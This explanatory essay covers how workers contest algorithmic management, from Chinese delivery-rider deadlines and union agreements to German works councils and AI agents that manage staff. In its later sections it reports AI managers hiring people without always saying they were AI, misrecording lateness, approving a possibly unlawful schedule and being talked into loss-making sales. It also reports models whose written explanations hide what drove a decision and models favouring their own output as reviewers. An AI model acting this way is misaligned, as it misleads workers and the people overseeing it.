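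Software that bases deadlines on past deliveries can have this effect even if nobody intends it. In a simplified example, an app allows 40 minutes for a trip and resets the limit every month to the average delivery time plus 5%. To avoid fines, riders finish in 90% of the time allowed. Each limit is then 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times the previous one, and after six months riders have 28.5 minutes. Riders who run red lights to protect their pay help to shorten the limit for riders who stop. If riders could appeal only errors, an individual appeal against the new limit would be hopeless, because the limit accurately reflects how fast riders now travel.

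Riders also had to answer for other people's delays. One told AFP reporters Seow and Zhang (2021) that the time allowed for a delivery included the time the restaurant took to prepare the food. Another said, "It's useless to complain." Ele.me responded to the *Renwu* article by adding a button that let customers offer to wait five more minutes, which critics saw as making customers responsible for a problem the platform had created.

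### What the state required

Chinese regulators told platforms in July 2021 to pay riders more than the minimum wage, free them from unreasonable algorithmic demands and give them access to a union, according to *China moves to protect food delivery drivers from digital exploitation* (Ye, 2021). National rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also require companies to protect workers' pay and rest when designing software that dispatches work.

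The early rules seem to have changed little. The Next Web describes the 2021 guidelines as "widely acknowledged and narrowly implemented". A researcher quoted in The China Project's *Meituan couriers go on strike in Shanwei* (2023) said that casual riders worried most about falling pay per order. Many were working two or three extra hours a day to earn the same income.

In April 2026 the central offices of the Communist Party and the government issued broader guidelines, under which platforms should consult unions and workers' representatives when they change the rules on allocating orders, prices or delivery times, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). The Next Web describes a stronger duty to negotiate over algorithms if a union asks, and to supply the information it needs. It presents these duties as binding but says the published text leaves enforcement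 unclear. The labour ministry followed with draft national rules in October.

### Which rules changed

Some platforms now force riders to rest. Under official guidelines on rest and pay, *新就业形态劳动者休息和劳动报酬权益保障指引*, companies negotiate maximum working hours with a union or workers' representatives. When a rider reaches the limit, the app has to stop sending orders for a time. Ele.me introduced compulsory breaks nationwide in August 2024, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Takeout Sites Meituan, Ele.me Step Up Efforts*. Caixin's *China’s Food Delivery Giants to Introduce Mandatory Rest Breaks for Riders* (2024) links the new rest policies to the outcry over a 55-year-old rider who collapsed and died in Hangzhou that September. Ele.me had started its breaks before he died, so the outcry can't explain its decision, but it may have put pressure on Meituan.

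The limits can still be very long. A scheme in Suzhou prompts riders to rest after four hours of continuous work and logs them off after 12, according to *骑手等红灯不扣时，柔性治理破解算法困局* (2026), a commentary in the newspaper 北京青年报. A rider whom one app has logged off could keep working on another unless the platforms share their records.

Meituan replaced late fines with points in stages. It began with its dedicated riders in 2022 and tested a version for casual riders in December 2024. That month it also promised to complete the change by the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024). *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* (赵, 2026) reports that the scheme now covers the whole country. Riders lose points for late deliveries and gain them for punctual ones. Those with too few points have to take training or temporarily stop receiving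 orders.

Lateness can therefore still cost a rider money. 陆 and 陈 (2026) report in *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了* that casual riders at Taobao Flash Sale, which belongs to Ele.me's owner, Alibaba, start with 70 points and earn a reward above 75. One late delivery takes away up to two points, so a rider with 76 could drop to 74 and lose the reward. A pause in orders could cost a rider more than a small fine, since a lost day costs roughly 260 yuan at the 2021 average earnings of 7,700 yuan a month.

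郭 (2026) reports in *企业与骑手坐下来谈 超时扣款能“挣”回来* that 14 riders' representatives from 13 regions met six representatives of the delivery company SF in Shenzhen in June 2026. Under their agreement, SF kept deductions for lateness in its city delivery business, but riders can earn the money back by completing set tasks, and they pay nothing if the delay wasn't their fault.

Delivery times in China began to change in the summer of 2026. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) describes a system that uses live traffic-light data and a rider's location to add time spent waiting at red lights to the delivery deadline. Platforms also agreed to assume an average speed of no more than 15 km/h when estimating arrival times for customers, which gives a three-kilometre ride at least 12 minutes. Delays in the restaurant no longer lower a rider's service score.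 Meituan expected the red-light system to cover more than a million riders by the end of the year.

The red-light system removes one cause of the shrinking deadline, because a rider who stops no longer loses time against one who runs the light. But if the rest of the deadline still depends on past speeds, riders could keep shortening it by rushing elsewhere.

Riders quoted in state media welcome the changes. Li Yipeng, who delivers in Suzhou, told Xinhua, "There is no need to run red lights anymore." A rider told China Daily that the app used to assign up to 12 orders at once and now stops at six or seven. These accounts are specific and plausible, but riders who dislike the new rules are less likely to appear in such reports. Meituan says riders' interests remained stable during its trials, but this is the company's own claim. Figures on accidents, hourly pay and suspensions before and after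 the changes would be more convincing.

### How much the union talks achieved

In March 2026 the All-China Federation of Trade Unions (ACFTU), the labour ministry and two business federations issued trial guidelines for negotiating over platforms' rules and algorithms. The ACFTU then held 68 meetings to collect workers' complaints. By 10 November all 18 companies it had approached had signed agreements, together covering more than 25 million workers. 赵 and Yicai Global's *China’s National Trade Union Secures New Protections for Gig Workers* (2026) list some of the commitments.

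| Company | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale | No pay deductions for late deliveries |
| Huolala, a goods transport platform also known as Lalamove | An overall commission of about 9% |
| Didi and T3, ride-hailing platforms | The local hourly minimum wage, written into the agreement |
| SF | 30 days' notice of major changes that affect income |
| ZTO, a parcel company | A review to identify malicious complaints |
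| T3 | A reply to drivers' appeals within 72 hours |

The talks were not the only cause of these changes. Fifteen months before the guidelines existed, Meituan promised to end fines for late deliveries. Dao Insights' *Why did Meituan go viral for ditching late delivery fines for riders* points to competition for riders after the retailer JD.com entered the food delivery market. The internet regulator was also pressing for changes and had obtained 139 commitments on algorithms from 14 platforms, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026).

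The agreements may still have made the changes more durable. 赵 describes an industry in which the first company to relax its rules expected to lose out, because a rival that still fined its riders could promise faster deliveries. Platforms can more easily accept slower deliveries if their competitors agree to the same terms. A rider who wins an appeal against one company can't change what its competitors do.

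### A union that riders can't replace

The Communist Party leads the ACFTU, the only union organisation Chinese law recognises, as the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (2022), a US government body, explains. Workers may not form independent unions. In 2021 police detained Chen Guojiang, who had organised riders under the name Mengzhu, for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour activism, told the American public broadcaster KPBS (2021) that the authorities would not accept anything resembling an independent union.

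Riders who think the ACFTU has accepted a bad deal therefore can't set up a rival union to seek a better one. The ACFTU also can't easily press a demand the government opposes, and it may be too close to the companies. In *Workers have a say on digital rules through collective bargaining*, a report on the 2025 talks, the chairman of Ele.me's trade union expresses the company's "respect and gratitude" to riders.

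Membership figures can also exaggerate how well the union represents riders. Officials in the city of Bengbu reported that by September 2022 they had recruited all platform delivery workers, including 1,900 food delivery riders. China Labour Bulletin, a workers' rights group, investigated the case of a local rider named Li and found that he was not a member.

The union's official status also has advantages. Asian Labour Review's *Reining in the Giants* notes its huge public resources. Yan Tian, a law professor at Peking University interviewed by 陆 and 陈, argues that organising by industry makes the union stronger than it would be inside one company, because platform workers are numerous and change jobs often. The union got 18 agreements in about eight months, whereas Italian unions needed court rulings just to learn how Glovo scored its riders. But this speed depends on the government wanting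 the same things as the riders.

*当平台算法学会“商量”，奔跑者才更有尊严* (王, 2026), a newspaper commentary, warns that a signed agreement doesn't guarantee changes to the prices and appeal results riders see in the app. Long hours, rest and injury protection still need more detailed terms. The 25 million workers covered are about 30% of China's 84 million platform workers, and most workers at small platforms and subcontractors are not yet covered. The ACFTU plans a second round of talks in cities with many orders, which should help show whether the national promises apply locally.

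### What German works councils can block

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council is independent of management and legally separate from the unions, although many council members belong to one. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer has another purpose for it.

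If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair can break a tie. The works council doesn't have a permanent veto, but an employer who bypasses the council risks a court order to stop. Rosa, the invented picker, got a warning after a conveyor jam. A works council at her warehouse could have refused to accept the scanning software until it excluded stoppages, and she would then not have needed to find the conveyor's fault log.

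Agreements can also cover software the company hasn't bought yet. At one German telecoms company, management has to outline its digital plans for the next two years and consult the works council before buying new technology. This gives employees a say before the company has paid for a system and trained its managers to use it.

Works councils are weaker when they can't see how the software works. *Algorithmic Management in the Food-Delivery Sector*, a case study of one German company, found no evidence that the company's software profiled individual couriers, but employee representatives lacked information about the system. Many couriers can't have a works council because they are self-employed or work in a delivery area run purely through an app.

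### The OECD experiment in three German firms

*Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD working paper, tested whether consultation can benefit both employers and workers. Researchers ran a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated algorithmic management system. They altered the system in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that, in their view, kept the productivity gains and improved job quality.

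The people involved judged that the productivity gains would survive under the agreed design, but nobody measured output under it in a real factory. The result is therefore weaker than Aloisi and De Stefano suggest when they present it as a finding that consultation preserved productivity. The judgement is still some evidence, since managers had reason to object if they expected production to fall. The paper itself calls for tests with more participants, industries and countries.

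German managers know that a works council can block monitoring software, so they have a reason to compromise. Consultation may achieve less where the employer can ignore what workers say. In the OECD's survey of managers, 63% of firms claimed to consult workers about these tools, but according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, they mainly consulted managers. TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, has an interest in stressing this.

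### What call-centre workers blame

Managers can also make a well-designed system feel unjust by how they use it. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in 2022 and early 2023 for *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*. Of these, 22 worked in Britain for BT or Teleperformance, and 12 worked in Greece for Teleperformance.

The workers objected to constant measurement, but most blamed managers, targets and the company's business model more than the software. Eleni, in Greece, said, "It's the supervisor . . . it's not from a computer." Rhys, at BT, described managers who changed what they monitored on a whim. A BT supervisor said directors' priorities changed every month and the pressure passed down to staff.

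Some targets ignored what the job required. BT recorded whether workers took their breaks on time, but a worker can't hang up on a customer when a break begins. A worker who has to follow the schedule for 96% of an eight-hour shift can be off it for about 19 minutes, so four calls that overrun by five minutes each are enough to miss the target. One worker described an older colleague who listened to customers before starting the work. He took longer than the targets allowed, and the company eventually managed him out.

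Many of the BT interviewees belonged to a union, and the researchers found several participants through union contacts, so the sample may lean towards people already critical of management. Managers can still use the software against workers. A detailed record of every pause makes it easier for a supervisor to get rid of somebody, and one worker described the statistics as tools managers could "attack you with".

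These findings suggest that negotiators should seek rules for managers' conduct as well as for the software. A works council could limit which statistics managers may use in discipline, or require managers to ask the worker for an explanation first. Without such rules, whether a worker is disciplined for a late break may depend on how lenient the supervisor is.

### Employers' objections to sharing decisions

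Delay is probably the best argument against giving workers a say over software. Platforms update their apps far more often than unions renegotiate agreements, and a company that discovers a dangerous routing error shouldn't have to wait for a conciliation board before fixing it. The two sides can reduce delays by agreeing in advance which changes need consent. A new penalty could require negotiation, while a safety fix could take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards. SF's 30-day notice period is similarly limited to major changes that affect income.

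Employers can also argue that workers' representatives don't understand the technology, and many probably don't. That is why German law lets works councils bring in an expert, normally at the employer's expense, when they have to assess AI. But engineers also miss things that workers know. Zhai Zhongguo, who delivers for JD, told Xinhua that guards at some housing compounds kept scooters out, so he needed at least 20 minutes to walk in and back. A developer looking only at the map might have allowed just enough time to ride to the door.

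A third objection is that negotiation exposes trade secrets. German works councillors must by law keep confidential any trade secrets the employer has identified, and they can negotiate over a deadline without reading the source code. Meituan has held 11 rounds of disclosure about how it assigns orders, sets prices and decides penalties, according to a researcher at its own institute. The company evidently considers some disclosure tolerable even in a fiercely competitive market, though disclosure may still carry risks.

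Negotiated rules can also burden people who had no part in negotiating them. If riders get more time, some customers will wait longer for dinner. That seems reasonable if it means fewer riders run red lights, but a works council might also protect a slow procedure mainly because its members are used to it.

### What a better rule does for one suspended courier

Dana, the invented courier, was locked out after three deliveries to the same tower block. If a union persuaded the platform to replace its 150-metre rule with handover codes, couriers who would never have appealed would no longer risk suspension over a bad location signal. The agreement would also protect couriers who had a good reason to stop 200 metres away, whose appeals might have failed because the location record was accurate.

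But Dana's account stays locked unless the agreement also covers earlier suspensions. Someone still has to examine the three deliveries, remove the flags and pay for the missed shifts. A union with thousands of members may not make one courier's case a priority. It may even accept a rule that harms a minority. For example, replacing fines with suspensions could suit most riders but hurt someone whose disability often makes them late.

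Negotiators can include individual appeals in the agreement. On T3's 72-hour timetable, Dana could complain on Friday evening and get an answer by Monday evening, whereas the EU's Platform Work Directive allows up to two weeks. But the company would still be judging its own decision. In Germany, an employer must also hear the works council before dismissing anyone, and a dismissal without that hearing is void. The employer can still go ahead over the council's objection, and the employee then has to sue to challenge the dismissal.

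## When AI agents assign work to people

Unions in China and works councils in Germany bargain mostly over rules that can be written down, such as a delivery deadline or a limit on monitoring. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to pursue a goal by taking actions such as sending emails, spending money and drawing up rotas. Because it can treat each case differently, there may be no fixed rule or formula for a worker to request or a union to negotiate.

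In 2026 a few businesses put such agents in charge of people. They are small and mostly experimental.

### A dismissal at an AI-run shop

Andon Labs, an AI research start-up, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the company gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to choose the stock and hire staff. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna interviewed applicants by phone, offered some of them jobs after one call of five to 15 minutes, and did not always disclose that it was an AI unless they asked. In *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website, Luna listed changes to employees' schedules among the week's decisions that no human had approved first.

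In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under Luna's handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. A simple program would have issued the warning after the third late arrival. But the handbook was lost from Luna's working memory, and the Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

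Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna still proposed only a warning, and agreed to dismissal after further prompting, when a member of staff pointed out that the employee had already received warnings. Luna then listed lateness, misuse of the company card, ignored instructions and unreliability as grounds, but also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

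These people had more influence than most headlines about the firing suggest. They decided when to raise the question, supplied a fact that changed the answer, and chose dismissal over the improvement plan. According to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Andon Labs says it steps in only if the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision, but here it stepped in to get a decision made.

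An employee who wants to object should go to Andon Labs, which is the legal employer and can overrule Luna. The dismissed employee could reasonably have argued that a rule no longer applies once a manager has let 11 late arrivals pass without recording them. The rule at Andon Market was in writing, but nobody could predict whether Luna would apply it, whereas workers can expect software with a fixed threshold to apply its rule, even though they often don't know what the rule is.

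Luna does not seem to have managed its staff harshly. One told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity", although Ynet quotes others who found working for an AI "nauseating". TechFeed reports that Luna and a second Andon agent approved all 26 leave requests they received. But leniency can harm workers too. Luna approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law.

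### Baristas in Stockholm and errands on RentAHuman

The second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas later filled a shelf, the "Hall of Shame", with Mona's strangest purchases. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця* (2026) adds that Mona told a barista to expect an event for 150 people that nobody had planned.

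The baristas could correct Mona about the eggs in one message because they had information it lacked and everybody wanted the same outcome. A barista who thinks a colleague always gets the better shifts has a harder case, because correcting the schedule would take some of those shifts away from the colleague.

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, has no shared workplace. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that AI agents search profiles by skill, location and price, post a task and pay when the worker finishes it. Tasks have included checking that a shop exists and watering a tree. The platform says more than 776,000 people have signed up, but signing up doesn't guarantee work. A reporter tried for two days for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) and earned nothing.

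The agent chooses the worker, and the platform releases the money automatically once someone marks the task complete. The agent's operator could presumably overrule it, but a worker in a dispute would first have to find that person. Otherwise the worker would have to turn to the platform, RentAHuman, which has a team of three according to the start-up investor Y Combinator. The Iranian lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary learned during registration that paid tasks were unavailable in Iran. The platform gave very little explanation and cited no specific law.

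### Reviewing two million decisions a day

Luna had only a few employees, so its managers could discuss one dismissal at length. An agent that allocates work in a large company would make far more decisions, most of them trivial.

Suppose an agent gives 10,000 workers 200 assignments each a day, such as the next parcel, shelf or phone call, for a total of 2 million decisions. If workers contest one in a thousand, the company receives 2,000 complaints a day. If each takes 20 minutes to review, the company needs about 83 reviewers working eight hours a day.

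The company may be able to afford that. If it used to have one supervisor for every 20 workers, it had 500 supervisors, six times as many people as it now needs to review complaints. But at $30 an hour for a reviewer's time, each complaint costs $10 to review, and the worker may have lost only $2 on a worse route. Few companies would willingly spend $10 to review a $2 loss, and few workers would bother to complain about one. Yet a worker who loses $2 five times a day loses $2,500 over a year of 250 working days.

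The company has cheaper options than reading every complaint separately:

- **Grouping complaints.** Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 complaints come from 30 shared causes, such as a building with poor phone reception. Investigating each cause for two hours takes 60 hours. The other 800 complaints still need 20 minutes each.
- **Correcting facts automatically.** Suppose 500 of those 800 complaints depend on a fact that software can check, such as whether a conveyor had stopped. Only 300 would then need a reviewer.
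- **Sampling.** Reviewers could also examine 400 randomly chosen decisions a day, whether or not anyone complained.

| Method | Hours a day | Reviewers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every complaint separately | 667 | 83 | Misses errors that nobody reports |
| Group complaints by cause | 327 | 41 | Still misses unreported errors |
| Group complaints and correct facts automatically | 160 | 20 | Depends on accurate logs |
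| Review a random sample of 400 | 133 | 17 | Misses rare, local faults |

Sampling measures how often the agent is wrong but corrects few of its errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, reviewers will find about eight errors in the day's sample and leave nearly 40,000 others in place. They will also miss most local problems. If a fault at one building affects 50 decisions a day, the sample has only a 1% chance of including any of them. Ten complaints that name the same building would reveal the fault much sooner. But workers can't complain about errors they haven't noticed, so a company needs both sampling and complaints.

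Automatic correction is safest if the software can accept a complaint but not reject one. For example, if a worker contests a penalty because the conveyor stopped, and the log shows the stop, the software can remove the penalty at once. If the log shows no stop, a person should review the complaint, because the log may be incomplete.

Letting workers adjust assignments before there is a dispute takes even less effort, because a repair worker who can swap a job in ten seconds doesn't need a 20-minute review of why the software assigned it. Adams-Prassl's *Regulating AI at Work* describes software that the telecoms company BT built to allocate repair jobs, with advice from the workers it would organise. The software matched workers to jobs more accurately and saved money, and the workers kept some say over their schedules and could respond to unforeseen events.

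### Written reasons and actual causes

When a program locks a courier's account at a set threshold, the company can find the exact reason in the code. A language model can write a much more readable explanation of its decision, but it generates that explanation the same way it generates any other text, so it may leave out what actually determined the decision.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7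 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but workers still can't assume that a clear explanation is true.

Luna's stated reasons for the dismissal may have been accurate, since the employee really had been late. But the lateness had gone on for weeks, and Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs intervened. A letter listing the lateness and the misuse of the card would not have explained why the dismissal happened that week. This omission matters most if the hidden cause is unlawful. For example, if a manager prompts an agent to reconsider an employee who has just joined a union, the agent can write an honest-looking letter about lateness.

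A better way to test a reason is to run the decision again with one fact changed, as Privacy International wants workers' representatives to be able to do. Suppose an agent gives a courier few evening deliveries and cites recent delays. The courier suspects the real reason was a customer's complaint about their accent. The company could rerun the allocation of one evening delivery 100 times with the complaint in the file and 100 times without it. If the courier gets the delivery in 30 runs with the complaint and 60 without it, the complaint affects the allocation, even though the agent cited only delays. Nobody can run this test on a human manager, who may also hide the real reason or not know it.

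Andon Labs ran a small version of this test, replaying the dismissal three times with each of seven models. TechFeed reports that four models recommended dismissal every time, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a further test, the much older GPT-4o recommended it in 20% of runs. Three runs per model are too few to measure consistency, because a model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time would do so in all three runs about a third of the time. But the differences between models seem large enough to matter. An employer that replaces one model with another could make its discipline stricter without changing its handbook, so it should notify workers of a new model as it would of a new rule.

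### Reviewers who know less, or are software

An agent can draw on months of messages, camera footage and the schedules of thousands of other workers before it assigns a job. A human reviewer with 20 minutes can't reconstruct all that. If a courier complains that another order would have suited them better, the reviewer would have to work out what every nearby courier was doing at the time. The Amsterdam judges demanded that a human reviewer have real influence, which is hard to achieve if the reviewer can't tell whether the agent was right.

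Reviewers can still do useful work if the company gives them narrower questions, such as whether the agent relied on false information, broke a rule on rest or lifting, or treated two similar workers differently. A reviewer can see that the agent gave a courier a 13-hour day without understanding how it compared 2,000 couriers.

A company may want another AI to review a worker's complaint because it is fast and can read the whole file. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). If a similar bias affects complaints, a model that compares its own schedule with a worker's alternative will tend to favour its own even when the worker's is better. Epoch AI tested research and analysis rather than workplace complaints,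 so the size of the effect on complaints is unknown. A company could reduce the risk by using a different model for the review and hiding which proposal came from the agent.

But a different model's opinion isn't necessarily independent. After the dismissal, Andon Labs replayed Luna's assessment of a possible replacement whose application had several worrying signs. All 21 replays, across seven models, recommended hiring the person. The models treated frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. The candidate might have been excellent, but a manager who counted the models' agreement as seven separate opinions would have been too confident.

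A company should therefore test an AI reviewer, as it would test a human reviewer, on complaints with known answers, including some where the worker is right but writes badly. Workers should also be able to reach a person. Research by the Aapti Institute found that data workers, who label examples for training AI, may have no way to appeal against removal if they have no human contact. In one firm where workers had a supervisor, someone under strain was able to discuss a lighter workload, a request that might not fit any category on a complaint form.

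### Who answers for the agent

At Andon Market, one company employs the staff and operates the agent, so a worker knows whom to blame even though Anthropic made the underlying model. An ordinary employer might rent the agent from a software company, which rents the model from an AI laboratory. If the agent wrongly cuts a worker's hours, the employer can say it didn't design the agent, the software company can say the employer wrote the instructions, and the laboratory can say it knew nothing about the worker.

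Adams-Prassl describes a similar problem with companies that run criminal-record checks for employers. Their automated reports often contain errors, such as mistaking one person for another, and get little or no manual review before they reach the employer. The applicant is then in a dispute with the employer over the screening company's mistake.

American law is beginning to let workers sue software suppliers. *From Hire to Fire*, a law review article, describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man over 40 sued a maker of hiring software after more than 100 rejections. He alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The court allowed a nationwide collective claim to proceed, but did not find that the software discriminated. The case matters for AI agents because one supplier's error can affect applicants to many employers at once.

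It would be simpler for workers if the employer had to answer for every decision about them and could recover the cost from its suppliers. The employer chose the agent and can read its contract with the software company, while the worker has probably never heard of that company. This wouldn't solve the problem on RentAHuman, where it may be unclear who the employer is. JURIST's commentary points out that an agent has no legal identity, so the contracting party might be the developer, the company that owns the account or the platform.

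The commentary also gives an example of a harm that a worker couldn't easily contest. A stalker could ask an agent to find out a person's daily routine. The agent could pay one worker to note when the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to record which car is parked outside a house. Any of these workers might refuse if they knew the purpose, but nobody has told them. For work of this kind, notice has to include who wants the task done and why.

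### Designing AI that people can contest

In *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), the design researcher Kar Alfrink and colleagues built a framework from a review of the literature on contestability. It lists five features a system should have: safeguards against harmful behaviour, ways for people to intervene in automated decisions, explanations, a route to human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. It also lists six practices for developers, including quality checks after the system is in use and third-party oversight.

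At Andon Market, checks after launch would have helped most. Comparing the handbook with the attendance records in the first month would have shown that the agent wasn't issuing the warnings it had promised. Human review alone didn't fix this, because Andon Labs reviewed the dismissal only after the problem had lasted for weeks. The framework comes from published proposals rather than a trial, so it is better evidence of what designers should consider than of what works.

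Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) summarises a study of ClueBot, a program that began removing vandalism from Wikipedia in 2010 and caught about 70% of it. Editors objected to letting software overrule them. They couldn't change the program, but they could take their objections to the people who approved it, who then went back to the developers. The developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgments, and error rates fell over time.

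The Wikipedia example is encouraging because complaints changed the program as well as individual decisions. But Wikipedia's editors are volunteers who discuss its rules in public and can leave without losing their income. Warehouse workers have no committee that can refuse to approve the company's software, unless they have something like a German works council.

Formal argumentation offers a more technical approach. Francesco Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation*, propose that systems represent the arguments for and against a decision and how they conflict. In a common version, an argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat all its attackers. Dana, the invented courier with three location flags, shows how this could work:

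1. The company argues that it should lock the account because three deliveries ended too far from the address.
2. Dana replies that location records are unreliable at that tower block.
3. The company answers that other couriers' records there are accurate.
4. Dana replies that those couriers used a different entrance, where the signal is better.

No one has rebutted Dana's last argument, so it is accepted and the company's answer is rejected. Dana's claim that the records are unreliable is therefore accepted too, and the account stays open. The result reverses if the company proves that the other couriers used the same entrance, and Dana can see that the case depends on this fact.

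This solves the problem of misleading explanations if the system calculates its decision from the arguments. If a language model decides first and then draws the diagram, the diagram may be as unreliable as any other explanation. Someone also has to judge whether each claim is true. The method suits suspensions, which involve a few facts and high stakes, much better than 200 assignments a day.

The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) is more sceptical of relying on reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 such policies and found that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Requiring human review can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame to the reviewer. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, before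 they adopt the algorithm. He also wants the public to be able to review that justification.

Green's criticism applies strongly to the reviewer who sees only an agent's fluent summary, and less to the Amazon manager who saw the conveyor jam and can clear the gap in a picker's record. Private employers don't face the democratic review that Green proposes for governments, so a regulator or a works council would have to demand the evidence instead. Adams-Prassl proposes a ban on all automated termination and a right to accurate employment decisions. The ban might not have covered the dismissal at Andon Market, where people reviewed and carried out the agent's recommendation. The right to an accurate decision would be more useful to someone in that position, because it wouldn't depend on how much the reviewers did.

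### What AI could do for workers

An AI can answer an objection immediately, which no human appeal system does reliably. If Dana's account locked at 8:10 on a Friday, Dana could explain about the tower block at once. An agent could compare the three flags with other couriers' records, find the same drift and unlock the account before 8:30. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, Dana might wait two weeks for a reply and lose about €900.

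The agent would need authority to reverse a suspension, and companies have some reason to hesitate to grant that authority. When Andon Labs and Anthropic tested an agent called Claudius as the manager of a shop in Anthropic's office, staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, according to The Next Web. If a courier can talk an agent into removing flags, persuasive couriers will do better than truthful ones who write badly. The agent should therefore check the objection against records, not judge it by how convincing it sounds, and refer serious safety complaints to a person.

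Workers could also use AI to prepare their own appeals. An assistant could read a suspension notice, note where it fails to give reasons, draft a data access request and track the deadline. This would help most those who aren't fluent in the language of the form. FareShare, a tool for ride-hail drivers in Washington State, has already made one part of an appeal much faster by automating the calculation of lost wages, but it doesn't make the driver's argument.

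If appeals were easier, more workers would complain. If workers in the earlier example contested 1% of assignments instead of 0.1%, the company would need 833 reviewers to read each complaint separately. It would probably give the job to an AI, and two programs might then exchange messages about a worker's shifts. Grouping complaints would become more valuable, since a union's assistant could combine 500 similar ones into one well-documented case, much as Uber drivers pooled their pay records.

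Andon Labs' hiring tests give an early indication that better information may change an agent's decisions only temporarily. After the company reminded the models of the dismissed employee's conduct, they recommended checking the new applicant's references before hiring in 18 of the 21 replays. But when Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring them, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then made at least one reference a condition of employment and turned the applicant down. Similarly, a worker who wins an objection would need the correction to be in a record that the agent has to follow the next time it assigns work.
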